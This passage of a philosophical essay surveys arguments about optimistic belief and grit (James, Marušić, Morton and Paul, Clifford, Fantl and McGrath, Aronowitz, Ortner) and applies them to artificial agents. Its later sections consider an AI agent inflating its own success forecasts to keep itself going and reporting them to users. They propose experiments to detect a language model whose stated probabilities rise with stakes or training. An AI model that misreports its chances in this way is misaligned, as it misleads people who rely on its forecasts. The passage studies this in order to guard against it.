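James's 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, gives social examples of beliefs that can help make themselves true. A person who assumes that a new acquaintance likes them will be warm and trusting, and so is more likely to be liked. A few robbers can loot a whole train because they can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else resists. If every passenger expected the others to resist, they would all resist, and nobody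 would try to rob trains. James concludes that it would be absurd to forbid belief ahead of the evidence where "faith in a fact can help create the fact".

Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.7 if its credence in success is at least 0.5, and 0.3 otherwise. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are then both calibrated, because agents that have them succeed 70% and 30% of the time, respectively. An agent that knows this rule can't work out from it which of the two credences to have, but it has a practical reason to prefer the higher one. If success is worth $100 and an attempt costs $50, the confident agent gains $20 on average by trying. The doubtful agent would lose $20 on average, so it is right not to try.

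James's argument is strongest here because the agent gives up no accuracy, but that depends on the numbers. If the agent needed a credence of at least 0.8 to raise its chance of success to 0.7, the only calibrated credence would be 0.3. An agent with a credence of 0.8 would still gain 20 on average from the project that costs 50, but it would also accept one that costs 75 and lose 5 on average. There is also only one calibrated credence if confidence helps gradually. For example, if the chance of success is 0.2 plus half the agent's credence, only a credence of 0.4 is calibrated. An agent certain of success would then succeed 70% of the time, which is better than 40% but well below the 100% it expects.

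The train example also requires many people to change their minds together. A passenger who is alone in expecting resistance may well be shot. James also limits his argument to facts that depend on us. On questions about physical nature, he thinks it wisest to withhold judgment until the evidence comes in, since there is rarely any hurry. His argument therefore gives the agent in the 100-day problem no reason to raise its credence that the new method works.

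### Deciding against the odds

*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) defends a bolder view. It describes a smoker who decides to quit after reading that most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often as many as eight to ten. The smoker has no reason to think they are an exception, so believing they will succeed means believing against the evidence. But if they tell their friends "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail", the decision hardly seems serious, and they have little reason to move their dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. Someone who knows the divorce rate faces the same problem when making a marriage vow.

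Marušić argues that a person can settle whether they will do something either by predicting it or by deciding it. When the action is up to them, they should decide, and should believe whatever follows from the decision. A smoker who has decided to quit should therefore believe that they will, even though their doctor, who has the same information, should think they will probably fail. This conflicts with evidentialism, the view that only evidence bears on what one should believe.

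An action is "up to" someone, in Marušić's sense, if they can fail only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking qualifies, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, because an applicant can do their best and still lose out to better ones. Restricting optimistic belief to such actions rules out most wishful thinking. Statistics about success still matter, since they help a person decide whether to try and how.

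Marušić accepts that people must sometimes give up self-knowledge in order to act, and he admits that this is an uncomfortable consequence of his view. In the Gospels, Christ tells Saint Peter that Peter will deny knowing him three times, and Marušić thinks Peter is right to go on believing that he won't. A smoker who believes at each attempt that he will quit, and succeeds on the ninth, will have been wrong eight times. Those false beliefs may be worthwhile for the smoker, but they would be a serious fault in anyone whose forecasts other people rely on.

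### Requiring more evidence before giving up

Morton and Paul, in *Grit*, object that people can seldom tell whether a difficult goal is up to them. A student who starts a doctorate doesn't know whether effort will be enough, since some students leave because they stop working and others because they discover they lack the ability. She can turn down a good job and move across the country for the degree while still doubting that she will finish it. Morton and Paul therefore let her begin with whatever credence her evidence supports, but they think that after she commits, she should require stronger evidence than before to lower it.

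They reach this view by asking why people give up. Temptation and frustration usually pass without ending a project. People who permanently abandon a goal they still value have often concluded that they would fail even if they kept trying. Rejections, poor grades and missed deadlines are evidence for that conclusion, though often weak. Grit, the capacity to persevere, is therefore partly a capacity to stay confident despite such evidence.

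Morton and Paul argue that believing one will succeed at a long and difficult task can be rational. They assume that a body of evidence sometimes permits more than one reasonable response. How a person responds depends on her evidential policy, the mostly unconscious habit that determines how strong new evidence must be before she changes her mind. She should first rule out any policy that is worse at getting at the truth. If several remain, she should have the one that best serves her goals. The usefulness of confidence therefore helps determine which policy she should have, but she never treats that usefulness as a reason to believe that she will succeed.

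Morton and Paul don't give a formula, but a calculation shows how much difference a policy can make. Suppose a physics student has a credence of 0.6 that she will get her degree if she keeps trying, and would change subjects if it fell below 0.4. She knows that failed exams are more common among students who never get the degree, but her evidence leaves open whether they are twice as common or only 1.2 times. If she assumes twice, her credence falls to 0.43 after one failed exam and 0.27 after a second, so she leaves. If she assumes 1.2 times, her credence is still 0.42 after four failed exams, and she leaves after the fifth.

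The student may assume the figure of 1.2 only while her evidence leaves the matter open. In a later paper, *Believing in Others*, Paul and Morton say that equally rational policies can't differ in expected accuracy and that nobody should trade accuracy for advantage. If the university's records showed that failed exams were twice as common among students who never graduate as among those who do, she would have to use that figure. So as records accumulate, people have less freedom to choose assumptions that help them persevere.

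Another difficulty is that Morton and Paul demand stronger evidence only for bad news, because despair ends a project while a little too much doubt does much less harm. Suppose the student gives failed exams a weight of 1.2 and passed exams a weight of 2. After five of each, her credence would rise from 0.6 to 0.95, although equal weights would leave it at 0.6. Morton and Paul's accuracy condition would presumably rule out a policy that turns a mixed record into near certainty, so their view can justify only a little extra confidence.

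Morton and Paul also think that the right policy depends on a person's surroundings. A student with little money who stays in a class and fails it may lose their funding and have to leave college. In such conditions, they say, it may be better to remain as sensitive to bad news after committing to a goal as before.

### How long to keep trying

Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends*, work out when extra optimism helps. Their agent divides its time between two options. A stable option always pays 1 per step. A striving option pays nothing for the first θ steps, after which its payment rises steadily, by α per step. The agent doesn't know θ and has to guess α, and the higher its guess, the more grit it has. It wants its total reward to be as large a share as possible of the best total available in hindsight, even in the worst case. With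 T steps in all, it should therefore pursue the striving option for

T − √(2T / guessed α)

steps and then, if that option still pays nothing, switch to the stable one permanently.

Suppose T is 100 and α is really 0.5. Agents that guess 0.08, 0.5 and 2 will give up after 50, 80 and 90 steps. Their total rewards depend on when the striving option starts to pay:

| Striving option starts to pay after | Guess too low (gives up at 50) | Correct guess (gives up at 80) | Guess too high (gives up at 90) | Never strives |
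|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 900 | 900 | 900 | 100 |
| 60 steps | 50 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| 85 steps | 50 | 20 | 56 | 100 |
| 95 steps | 50 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

The most optimistic agent does better than the accurate one only if the rewards start between steps 80 and 90, and even then it would have earned more by never striving. But it loses at most 10 compared with the correct guess, while the agent that guesses too low can lose up to 575. With rewards this large, being moderately too optimistic is the safer error. That would change if each step of striving itself reduced the agent's reward, or if the agent could have used the time for something much better than the stable option.

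Blum and colleagues distinguish optimism from tolerance for discomfort. In another version of their model, the agent has to take the stable option often enough to build up a reserve. Agents that can tolerate more discomfort or that receive financial support can then explore for longer. Someone who gives up early may therefore have an accurate view of their prospects but lack the tolerance or money to continue.

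### Pessimism traps

Caution that is reasonable for each person can still harm a group. *Resisting Pessimism Traps* (Morton, 2022) considers members of marginalised groups whose evidence suggests they will fail at an ambitious goal. Such a person may sensibly choose something safer, but the group then has one fewer example of success, so the next person in a similar position has even less reason for confidence. Morton calls this a pessimism trap.

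*Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025) models these traps as information cascades. People choose one after another between an ambitious option, A, and a modest one, B. A is better, but nobody knows this. Each person has a private clue about which is better, which is right with a fixed probability above one half, and sees what earlier people chose but not how well they did. Once B has been chosen two more times than A, the next person's clue can't outweigh that record, so they choose B even if their clue points to A. Everyone after them does the same. Even though each person reasons perfectly, a long line of people will get stuck on B in about 31% of cases if the clues are right 60% of the time.

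Optimism could break the pessimism trap, but it would put the optimist at a disadvantage. Suppose the first two people choose B and the third has a clue in favour of A. Choosing A would help later people, provided they know that she acted on her own clue, but it would give her only a 40% chance of being right, compared with 60% if she followed the others. Morton likewise argues that individual optimism is rarely the right response to such a trap, because a person who pursues a difficult goal while ignoring signs of failure gives up other opportunities.

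Blum and colleagues propose a subsidy for A instead. If the right choice is worth 1, a subsidy between 0.2 and 0.54 would lead the third person to follow her own clue. A smaller subsidy would have no effect. A larger one would make everybody choose A, so nobody would learn anything from their choices, and people would go back to B when the subsidy ended. If clues are right 60% of the time, the subsidy would be needed for fewer than 20 rounds on average. The model leaves out the investment and risk that ambitious choices involve. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, Ravichandran (2026) presents it alongside the model of grit, which does include a period of investment.

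### What studies of people have found

Bortolotti (2018), in *Optimism, Agency, and Success*, reviews research on whether optimistic beliefs help people reach their goals. Much of it concerns positive illusions, which are favourable beliefs about oneself and one's future that come from biased reasoning, such as taking in good news and dismissing bad news. The results are mixed:

- Sandra Murray and colleagues had couples rate themselves and each other. People who saw their partners more favourably than the partners saw themselves tended to have happier and more stable relationships. Over time the ratings became more accurate, apparently because the partners came to live up to them. But another study, of couples who had been married for a long time, found more satisfaction among those who saw each other realistically.
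- Men with HIV were more optimistic about not developing AIDS than men without the virus. The more optimistic men also did more to protect their health.
- Students who overrated their academic ability felt better at first, but they gradually lost interest in their studies and their self-esteem fell. Their results were no better than those of more realistic students.

Bortolotti concludes that the size of the error matters less than what the belief leads a person to do. Optimism helps when it makes people feel capable of handling their problems and makes their goals seem desirable and attainable, but it does harm when it makes them feel invulnerable. The studies fit this view, but most of them compare people who already differ in optimism, so can't show that optimism caused the better outcomes. For example, a happy relationship may lead people to idealise their partners.

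Differences in resources can also produce a misleading correlation between optimism and success. Wilson and VanderWeele note in *Rational Optimism* (2024) that people with more education and higher social status are more optimistic on average, probably because they have better reasons to be. They would often do better even if optimism had no effect.

Research on grit has similar problems. Morton and Paul report that people with high grit scores are more likely to get through initial training at West Point, the US military academy, and do better at Ivy League universities and in the National Spelling Bee. They also cite a meta-analysis by Credé and colleagues that gives reason to doubt the size of the effect. The best-known studies followed people with considerable advantages, so the results may not apply to poor students, for whom many schools have designed lessons in grit.

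There is clearer evidence that people are overconfident about long undertakings. Bortolotti cites research in which people underestimated their own chance of divorce even when they knew how common divorce was. Wilson and VanderWeele mention a survey in which 94% of college professors rated their own work as above average. Some people in such a group will be right about themselves, but the group as a whole is overconfident.

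Wilson and VanderWeele distinguish four kinds of optimism, which helps to separate sensible confidence from this sort of error. An entrepreneur might expect to succeed because of her experience and savings (resourced optimism) or because she is determined to work hard (agentive optimism). She might also expect to succeed for no reason (groundless optimism), or pay attention to what is going well without predicting anything (perspectival optimism). The first two can be rational if their grounds are true and strong enough to support the expectation. A fit and determined person who expects to climb Everest without supplies has true grounds, but they are too weak. Groundless optimism is never rational, while Wilson and VanderWeele judge perspectival optimism mainly by its practical and moral effects.

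Agentive optimism comes closest to what James and Marušić had in mind, since the person is confident because of their own effort. Wilson and VanderWeele suggest that this optimism can reinforce itself, because confidence leads to effort and effort makes success more likely. But an agent with this optimism doesn't need to believe against the evidence, because its commitment to work hard is part of the evidence.

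### Risk and ignored warnings

The main objection is that confident people take excessive risks and miss signs that they should stop. Morton and Paul give an example from Princeton, where a bad grade in organic chemistry can ruin a student's chances of getting into medical school. Advisers suggested that struggling students drop the course and retake it later or elsewhere. Most white and Asian students agreed, but Black students more often persisted past the deadline for dropping it, and many got low grades. Morton and Paul also cite research showing that people who respond to poverty and discrimination with sustained hard work have higher rates of hypertension and heart disease than equally determined people in better circumstances.

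Bortolotti replies that optimism doesn't require denying danger. The optimistic men with HIV took more care of their health because they thought their actions would make a difference. She would encourage people to believe they can cope with setbacks, and discourage the belief that setbacks won't happen. Morton and Paul reply that confidence should always give way to compelling evidence, and that people for whom failure would be catastrophic may be better off without a policy that favours grit.

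These replies support extra confidence only where the evidence is unclear, effort matters, and the person could recover from failing. It is also hard for people to tell whether they are persevering sensibly or ignoring a warning, since both involve discounting bad news. They can make this easier by deciding at the start what result would make them stop, as Blum and colleagues' agent does.

### Does software need confidence?

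Much of the case for confidence in humans is that it counters fear and discouragement. The climber's doubts make him tremble, and the student's failures make her want to give up. If a program has no such feelings, confidence can't help it in this way.

But a program's beliefs can affect its success without involving feelings. Suppose a program spends ten hours on any task that it gives at least a 50% chance of success and two hours on any other. If it succeeds 70% of the time with ten hours and 30% with two, then a credence of either 0.7 or 0.3 would be calibrated, as in James's kind of case. Blum and colleagues' agents are also only formulas, yet they persist for longer when they guess a higher α.

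People find it hard to keep working at something they expect to fail at, so they may need confidence to persist. But a programmer can change a program's behaviour directly, without inflating its forecast. If the program always spends ten hours on a task, its chance of success is 0.7 whatever it believes, so 0.7 is the only calibrated credence. Similarly, a programmer who wants an agent to keep trying for 90 steps can set that limit and leave its estimate of α accurate.

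The case is less clear for language models because they learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people getting discouraged. A model might abandon a problem after writing that it looks hopeless, and an encouraging instruction might keep it working. Studies of couples, patients and students can't settle whether this happens. An experiment could test it by giving a model the same tasks with and without encouragement, under the same limit on computing time, and recording how long it worked and how often it succeeded. Some of the tasks should be impossible, to show how much of the extra persistence was wasted. The experimenters should also ask the model to estimate its chance of success each time, because encouragement might raise its estimates without improving its results.

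Another reason Morton and Paul's argument is weaker for software is that it applies when the evidence leaves open how much a setback should count. This is common for a person who will attempt only one doctorate, but a developer can run the same program on thousands of similar tasks and record how often it recovers from a given kind of failure. Once that rate is known, the program must use it to meet Morton and Paul's own accuracy condition.

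## Whether optimism should be a belief or only a working assumption

An agent can have good reason to try a method it expects to fail nine times out of ten. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent may also believe that the method will work, on the grounds that this belief would be useful or would lead it to learn more.

### Clifford's shipowner

The mathematician W. K. Clifford made the classic case against such beliefs in his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. In his example, a shipowner plans to send an old ship to sea with emigrants on board. He doubts its condition but talks himself out of his doubts, and sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the emigrants' deaths because he formed his belief by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated them. Clifford adds that the owner would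 have been just as guilty if the ship had happened to arrive safely.

Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence (Fremstedal, *Rational Hope Against Hope?*). According to Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, Clifford thought that beliefs based on weak evidence are likely to be false and to cause damage when people act on them. He also thought that they lead to more poorly supported beliefs and make people credulous. Most evidentialists today defend the rule as a requirement of rationality rather than morality.

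An accurate belief would not by itself have saved the emigrants. The shipowner could have put the chance of sinking at 20% and still sent the ship out, since the insurers would cover his loss. But he would then have known the risk he was taking with other people's lives, and could have answered truthfully if anyone asked. By changing his belief instead, he hid the risk from himself and everyone who relied on his word.

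Pragmatists reply that practical reasons can bear on belief too. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, give the example of a demon who will torture someone's family forever unless that person believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Holding one false belief seems better than letting that happen. William James defended a much narrower exception. According to Ziska, he permitted belief without adequate evidence only when a person faces a live choice between two hypotheses, the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and both choosing and refusing to choose would have serious consequences. The shipowner can't use this defence, because he could have had the ship inspected, and neither can the agent in the 100-day problem, whose evidence already supports a definite figure of 10%.

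A common objection to pragmatism is that people can't believe something just because the belief would benefit them. As Quanbeck and Worsnip explain, someone who stood to earn a million dollars by believing that 2 + 2 = 5 might take a drug to cause the belief, but couldn't arrive at it by thinking about the money. The objection applies less to software, since a programmer can set a program's credence to a higher number.

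### When a mistake would be expensive

Evidentialism implies that two people with the same evidence for a claim are equally justified in believing it. Fantl and McGrath (2002) deny this in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*. They describe a traveller at a station in Boston. A stranger tells her that the train about to leave makes all the small stops, including Foxboro, and says he was told so when he bought his ticket. If she is going to see friends in Providence and hardly cares about the stops, his word seems good enough for her to know that the train stops at Foxboro. But if her career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly, she ought to check, and it no longer seems right to say that she knows. Her evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what she stands to lose. The view that knowledge can depend on stakes in this way is called pragmatic encroachment.

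Evidentialists have other explanations. Richard Foley would say that the two travellers' beliefs are equally rational but that only one of them is responsible, given everything the traveller cares about. Keith Lehrer suggests that a person may know something and still be wrong to say "I know" when a great deal hangs on it. Fantl and McGrath concede that the train cases don't refute evidentialism on their own, so they also argue from the connection between knowledge and action:

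1. The traveller knows that the train stops at Foxboro.
2. She knows that if it does, boarding at once is the best thing she can do.
3. So she knows that boarding at once is the best thing she can do.
4. So it is rational for her to board at once.

When her career is at stake, the conclusion is false, because she should check first. The second premise is true, since checking would be wasted effort if the train does stop there. So the first premise must be false. Fantl and McGrath generalise this into the principle that a person is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. By "justified" they mean that her evidence is good enough for knowledge.

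A short calculation shows how the stakes matter. Suppose that acting on a claim gains G if the claim is true and loses L if it is false, compared with not acting on it. With a credence of c, the expected result is cG − (1 − c)L, so acting pays when

c > L / (G + L).

| Action | Gain if true (G) | Loss if false (L) | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board unchecked, on holiday | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
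| Board unchecked, career at stake | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Back a cheap long shot | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Try the new method for a day, 100 days left | 40 | 0.6 | 0.015 |

If the stranger's word supports a credence of 0.95, that is high enough for the holidaymaker to board without checking. The traveller whose career is at stake would lose 4 on average by doing the same (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99). As the possible loss grows, the credence she needs approaches 1. Fantl and McGrath accept that if the possible loss were infinite, a person would not be justified in any relevant belief unless she was absolutely certain of it, even the belief that she has hands.

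So encroachment usually supports caution. The long shot in the table suggests that it doesn't also let a big enough prize justify belief on thin evidence. An agent that gives the long shot a 2% chance should back it, for an expected gain of 1, but it would be strange to say that the agent believes it will succeed when it expects to lose 98 times out of 100. Fantl and McGrath's principle states a condition that every justified belief has to meet, so it can disqualify a belief but can't make up for missing evidence. They also deny that rewards and threats attached to believing affect justification. They say that someone who will suffer great pain for believing that George W. Bush is president has a reason to get rid of the belief but is still justified in holding it.

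Some philosophers let the threshold fall. Quanbeck and Worsnip report versions of encroachment on which a person needs less evidence when failing to believe would have bad consequences. They also describe Worsnip's objection that nobody has found a principle that counts the traveller's career as relevant and reliably excludes bribes and threats. A falling threshold would do little for an optimist anyway. It might fall from 0.95 to 0.8, for example, but the agent in the 100-day problem would need it to fall below 0.1.

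Quanbeck and Worsnip prefer the view that the evidence sometimes permits either believing a claim or suspending judgment, and that practical considerations then decide between the two. In one of their cases, a friend who is average in every relevant way starts a doctorate in a field where about one student in four doesn't finish. Perhaps loyalty can move someone from "I don't know" to "I believe you'll finish". But the friend's chance of finishing is still about three in four, and a person who had to bet on the outcome should use that figure.

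An agent that works with credences can avoid most of this dispute. It gives the train a 95% chance of stopping at Foxboro whoever is asking, and compares that figure with the threshold for each decision. The dispute matters more when the agent makes statements without giving probabilities. It can reasonably tell the holidaymaker "The train stops at Foxboro", but telling the other traveller the same thing is dangerous because she may take it to mean that she needn't check.

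### Can a less accurate belief help an agent to learn?

Aronowitz's *Exploring by Believing* (2021) gives the optimist a more interesting argument, because it appeals to accuracy rather than comfort or profit. Aronowitz argues that the features of action that force an agent to choose between learning and immediate reward are also present in belief. One way of believing may look more accurate on current evidence, while another offers better opportunities to learn and so more accuracy in the long run. She thinks the second is sometimes rational, so what an agent should believe now depends partly on what it expects to do later.

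Ye, in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, gives an artificial example in which a person has a credence of 1/2 in each of two ways the world might be. God promises to tell her which is right if she first shifts her credences to 1/3 and 2/3. Ye measures accuracy with the Brier score, here the negative of the sum of squared errors, so 0 is perfect. If she keeps her credences, she scores −1/2 now and −1/2 later, or −1 in total. If she shifts, she can expect −5/9 now and 0 later. Shifting therefore lowers her expected accuracy by about 0.06 at first and raises it by 0.5 afterwards.

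The obvious reply is that exploring takes a change in action, and that the beliefs can stay where they are. The same scoring rule can test this reply on the 100-day problem. Suppose someone scores the agent's credence that the new method works on each of the first ten mornings, before the day's work starts. The expected totals, calculated from the original 10%, are:

| Credence on the first morning | What the agent does | Expected accuracy over ten mornings |
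|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never tries the new method | −1.80 |
| 50% | Tries it on the first day | −0.50 |
| 10% | Tries it on the first day | −0.18 |

The agent can keep its credence at 10% and run the trial, which is better than either of the first two rows. If those rows were its only options, Aronowitz would be right, and inflating the credence would be worth a poor score on the first morning. In Ye's example the better option isn't available, because God gives the information only in return for a change of belief.

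The argument therefore works only when an agent can't get the evidence without the belief. Ye thinks people are often in this position. They are better at finding flaws in reasoning that goes against what they believe, so a person who switches sides may notice mistakes in her old view. A scientist who becomes confident in a theory will also be more eager to run the experiments that could confirm it. Citing Aronowitz, Ye adds that pretending to hold the belief is sometimes not enough. Ye acknowledges that this may apply only to agents who are not ideally rational, and expects beliefs to depart from the evidence less often as an inquiry goes on and there is less left to learn.

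Even scientists may not need to believe a theory in order to pursue it. Fleisher, in *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, recalls how Barry Marshall and Robin Warren took up a bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers that the field had largely abandoned in the 1950s. Most specialists blamed excess acid when the two men began this work, which later won them a Nobel Prize. Fleisher says that they "endorsed" the explanation. To endorse a theory is to commit to working on it, which a researcher can do without believing that it is true. According to *A Defense of Endorsement*, endorsement can also be more resilient than belief. That makes sense because a researcher who learns that all her colleagues disagree should probably become less confident, but she may still have good reason to continue the experiment.

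Some evidence points the other way. *Cautious Exploitation*, a study of how organisations search for better options, separates how they update their beliefs from any explicit strategy of exploring. It finds that slow updating works well in a wide variety of settings when the organisation nearly always picks what currently looks best. A simple example suggests why. Suppose an agent expects 0.8 from a new option and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result. After a first result of 0, it still expects 0.72. If its alternative pays 0.6 and the new option keeps returning 0, the agent will try it three times before giving up, which is sensible if results are noisy. Slow updating therefore makes the agent explore without an explicit strategy for doing so. But the agent could also use the slow-moving estimate only to choose its actions, and keep a second, properly updated estimate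 to report when asked.

### Accepting what one doesn't believe

Using optimism only as a working assumption resembles what the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called acceptance, a policy of using a claim as a premise. Belief, for him, is a disposition to feel that the claim is true. People can adopt a policy at will, but they can't choose what they feel is true. Ziska cites similar advice from Descartes, who recommended keeping the conduct of life apart from the search for truth. Descartes wrote that when people must choose between alternatives they know nothing about, they should keep to their choice as firmly as if they had made it for clear reasons, unless a reason against it turns up.

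Morton and Paul consider whether acceptance could explain how people persevere for years, and conclude that it can't. Their most convincing example of acceptance, taken from Michael Bratman, is a person who believes that a two-storey ladder is in good order but accepts in planning that it may not be, because a fall would be so harmful. Acceptance makes her more careful than her beliefs alone would. But the same caution would lead a would-be novelist not to assume success, since being wrong would mean years of work, frustration and missed opportunities. Accepting that she will probably be celebrated, while believing that she has almost no chance, would be like accepting that the ladder is sound while believing that it isn't. Morton and Paul allow a possible exception for someone who cares about nothing else. Otherwise, they say, the belief itself has to justify carrying on.

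The threshold formula shows where this objection succeeds. Suppose the novelist gives herself a 2% chance of success, with a loss of 1 if she fails and a net gain of 9 if she succeeds. The threshold is 10%, so writing would lose her 0.8 on average, and adopting success as a premise would only hide the loss. But if success would bring 99, she has reason to write even though she expects to fail, because her 2% credence is above the new threshold of 1%. Acceptance can't justify the decision to start, but once she has decided, it lets her plan the second volume as though the first will find a publisher, without repeatedly reconsidering the odds.

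It may be hard to act on an optimistic assumption for long without coming to believe it. Fremstedal discusses a similar proposal about religion, going back to John Stuart Mill, that people may hope for an afterlife without enough evidence to believe in one. The philosopher Jeff Jordan objects that people who act on this hope, by joining in rituals and giving time and money to a religion, will tend to end up believing, since behaviour influences belief. Fremstedal agrees that this makes the position unstable in practice, even if hope and belief are different in principle.

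*The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) raises a more basic difficulty by arguing that someone who agrees with a statement but doesn't live by it doesn't fully believe it. If so, we could hardly say that an agent doubts the new method if it acts in every way as if the method works. But an agent running a one-day trial keeps the old equipment and would refuse an even-money bet on the result. A wide enough range of its choices would reveal its 10% credence, regardless of how it acted on the first morning.

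### Planning on an assumption one needs

An informal exercise shows how quickly a working assumption can turn into a belief. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), Raemon describes asking people to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in their heads, writing out a complete plan with a probability for each step before making a move. Three junior AI alignment researchers each decided that a hard level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. When it turned out to be false, they did the same with a second assumption and then a third, though one of them came down to 60% after a failure. All nine predictions were wrong, which would happen less than once in 10,000 tries if the probabilities had been right and the attempts independent.

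This involved a handful of people playing a game whose puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive. A later group, which included more experienced people, seemed to do better. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability. Still, Raemon heard the original three say explicitly that they wouldn't normally think the assumption likely, just before they called it likely.

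The planners' starting point was reasonable. If every plan fails when the assumption is false, the best plan is whichever works when it is true, whether its probability is 70% or 5%. They could have accepted the assumption, recorded its probability as 5%, and made the same plan. The higher figure didn't improve the plan, but it could easily have distorted the decision to go ahead. If there is as much to lose as to gain, an attempt is worthwhile at 70% but foolish at 5%, when the planners would do better to spend another ten minutes thinking.

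They were also wrong that everything depended on the assumption, because after each failure they came up with another one that might make the level solvable. Someone who writes down a low probability has more reason to look for alternatives before committing than someone who has talked himself up to 70%. Raemon tells the story because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has complained that people reason this way when planning for AI, where a mistake would do much more harm than losing a game. They say that if some assumption fails then everyone is doomed, so they may as well assume that it holds.

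### Keeping a machine's forecasts apart from its decisions

An artificial agent can avoid the planners' mistake by keeping its forecasts, which depend only on evidence, separate from its decision rule, which can be as optimistic as its designers like. Some of the simplest optimistic agents already do this. For example, an agent that uses an exploration bonus stores the average reward it has observed and adds the bonus only when it chooses an action, so the stored average remains an estimate based only on evidence. R-MAX builds optimism into its model, so a programmer who wanted estimates without it would have to store them separately.

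The main benefit of treating optimism as only a working assumption is that other people can use the agent's forecast. Suppose an agent offers to repair a machine and has a 10% chance of success. The owner gains 7 if the repair works and loses 3 if it doesn't, so she should agree only if the chance is above 30%. If the agent reports 10%, she declines. If it has convinced itself that the chance is 50% to keep itself going, and reports that, she agrees, expecting to gain 2 on average but actually losing 2. A second owner who has 99 to gain and 1 to lose should agree at either figure. The agent can't know every owner's threshold in advance, but reporting 10% lets both owners decide correctly.

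In Morton and Paul's account of perseverance, a committed person may reasonably lose confidence more slowly than an observer would. A bookmaker taking bets on her success should adjust the odds with every new piece of evidence, but she should not revise her own expectations that readily. They think she can sincerely tell others that she expects to succeed, although a listener may be wise not to take her word for it. People who rely on an AI agent are in a bettor's position, so they need the bookmaker's estimate. A person may find it hard to keep that estimate alongside her own more optimistic one, but a program can store both.

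*A Defense of Endorsement* argues that asserting what one merely endorses can be sincere, since it isn't deceptive. That is plausible at a scientific conference, where the audience knows that speakers champion theories they aren't sure of. But a customer who asks an agent whether a repair will work has no such understanding with it. If the agent answers "yes" because it is assuming success, it misleads her, so it should say which of its statements are forecasts and which are working assumptions. Staffel argues that credences and suspended judgments are suitable while reasoning is still under way, and beliefs only at its end, which gives an agent that is still exploring another reason to be cautious about flat answers.

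Separate forecasts also make errors easier to find and correct. If an agent gives each of 400 independent tasks a 10% chance of success, about 40 should succeed, and a total far outside the range from 28 to 52 would mean its forecasts are wrong. If the agent has inflated some forecasts to motivate itself, nobody can tell from a bad total whether the error came from misreading the evidence or from the deliberate inflation. Designers can also make a bold agent cautious for a dangerous job by changing its decision rule, without first correcting its beliefs.

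Keeping the forecast separate from the decision is harder in a language model, where a single network may produce both. Training that makes the model more persistent might also make it more hopeful, as Jordan expects of people who live by a hope. The model may not report honest probabilities even when instructed to.

An experiment could vary the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. The model would get the same task several times, with different rewards for success and penalties for failure. Each time, it would state its chance of success and decide whether to attempt the task. Its decisions should follow the L/(G + L) threshold, or whatever bolder rule its designers have chosen, but its stated probability should not change. If the probability rises whenever the reward does, the model is doing what the puzzle players did.

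The experimenters would have to hold effort constant, because a model that works for ten hours to win a large prize may have a better chance than one that gives up after two, and its forecast should reflect that. They could fix the working time, or ask for the chance of success given a stated number of hours. They would also have to make the model attempt a random sample of the tasks it turned down. Otherwise they would learn the outcomes only of tasks it was hopeful about. And they should offer it bets at various odds to check whether its choices match the probabilities it states. If a model gives itself a 10% chance of success but accepts an even-money bet on succeeding, and has no later use for what it would learn, then either its credence is higher than it reports or it is following an optimistic rule where optimism has no purpose.

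If training continued, passing the test once would not be enough. The experimenters would need to repeat it with the same tasks and evidence after each round of training that rewards persistence, and check whether the agent's stated probabilities had risen even though its success rate had not.

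## Whether experience will correct an optimistic mistake

An optimistic agent can forecast honestly and still act on a false assumption. The case for optimism is that this does little harm, because the agent soon sees that it was wrong and does something else. But the agent's observations may not reveal the mistake, and even if they do, the agent may no longer be able to do better.

### A door that never opens

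*Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) describes a task with two states. The agent starts in the first state, where it has two actions. Neither ever leads to the second state, but the agent doesn't know this. An optimistic agent assumes that its actions have some small chance of leading there, that the second state gives the highest possible reward, and that the agent can stay there.

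Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.6 per step, the other gives 0, and the highest possible reward is 1. An optimistic agent believes that each action has some chance of leading to a state where it would receive 1 per step forever. However small that chance, the agent expects to reach the state eventually if it keeps trying. If it cares only about its average reward over an endless future, the length of the wait makes no difference, so it ignores the actions' immediate rewards and takes whichever seems more likely to lead there. If no such state exists, an optimist that favours the action it has tried less often will take each about half the time and average 0.3 per step forever instead of 0.6.

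No run of failures can prove that success is impossible. A thousand failures in a row would be extremely unlikely if each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of success, but they would happen 99.9% of the time if the chance were 1 in a million.

Ortner connects this with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a hypothesis is empirical only if observations could refute it, and that refutable hypotheses allow science to progress. Optimism normally works for the same reason, because experience refutes false hopes. But no finite number of trials can refute the claim that a chance is above zero, because the claim is about an endless series of trials. Popper advised rejecting statistical hypotheses that make the observations very improbable. Ortner points out that no single cut-off works for every task, because real chances can be as small as one likes, so the agent may give up one step too early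 wherever it sets the limit. He suggests that Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies a religious life, has the same flaw.

### When to stop trying

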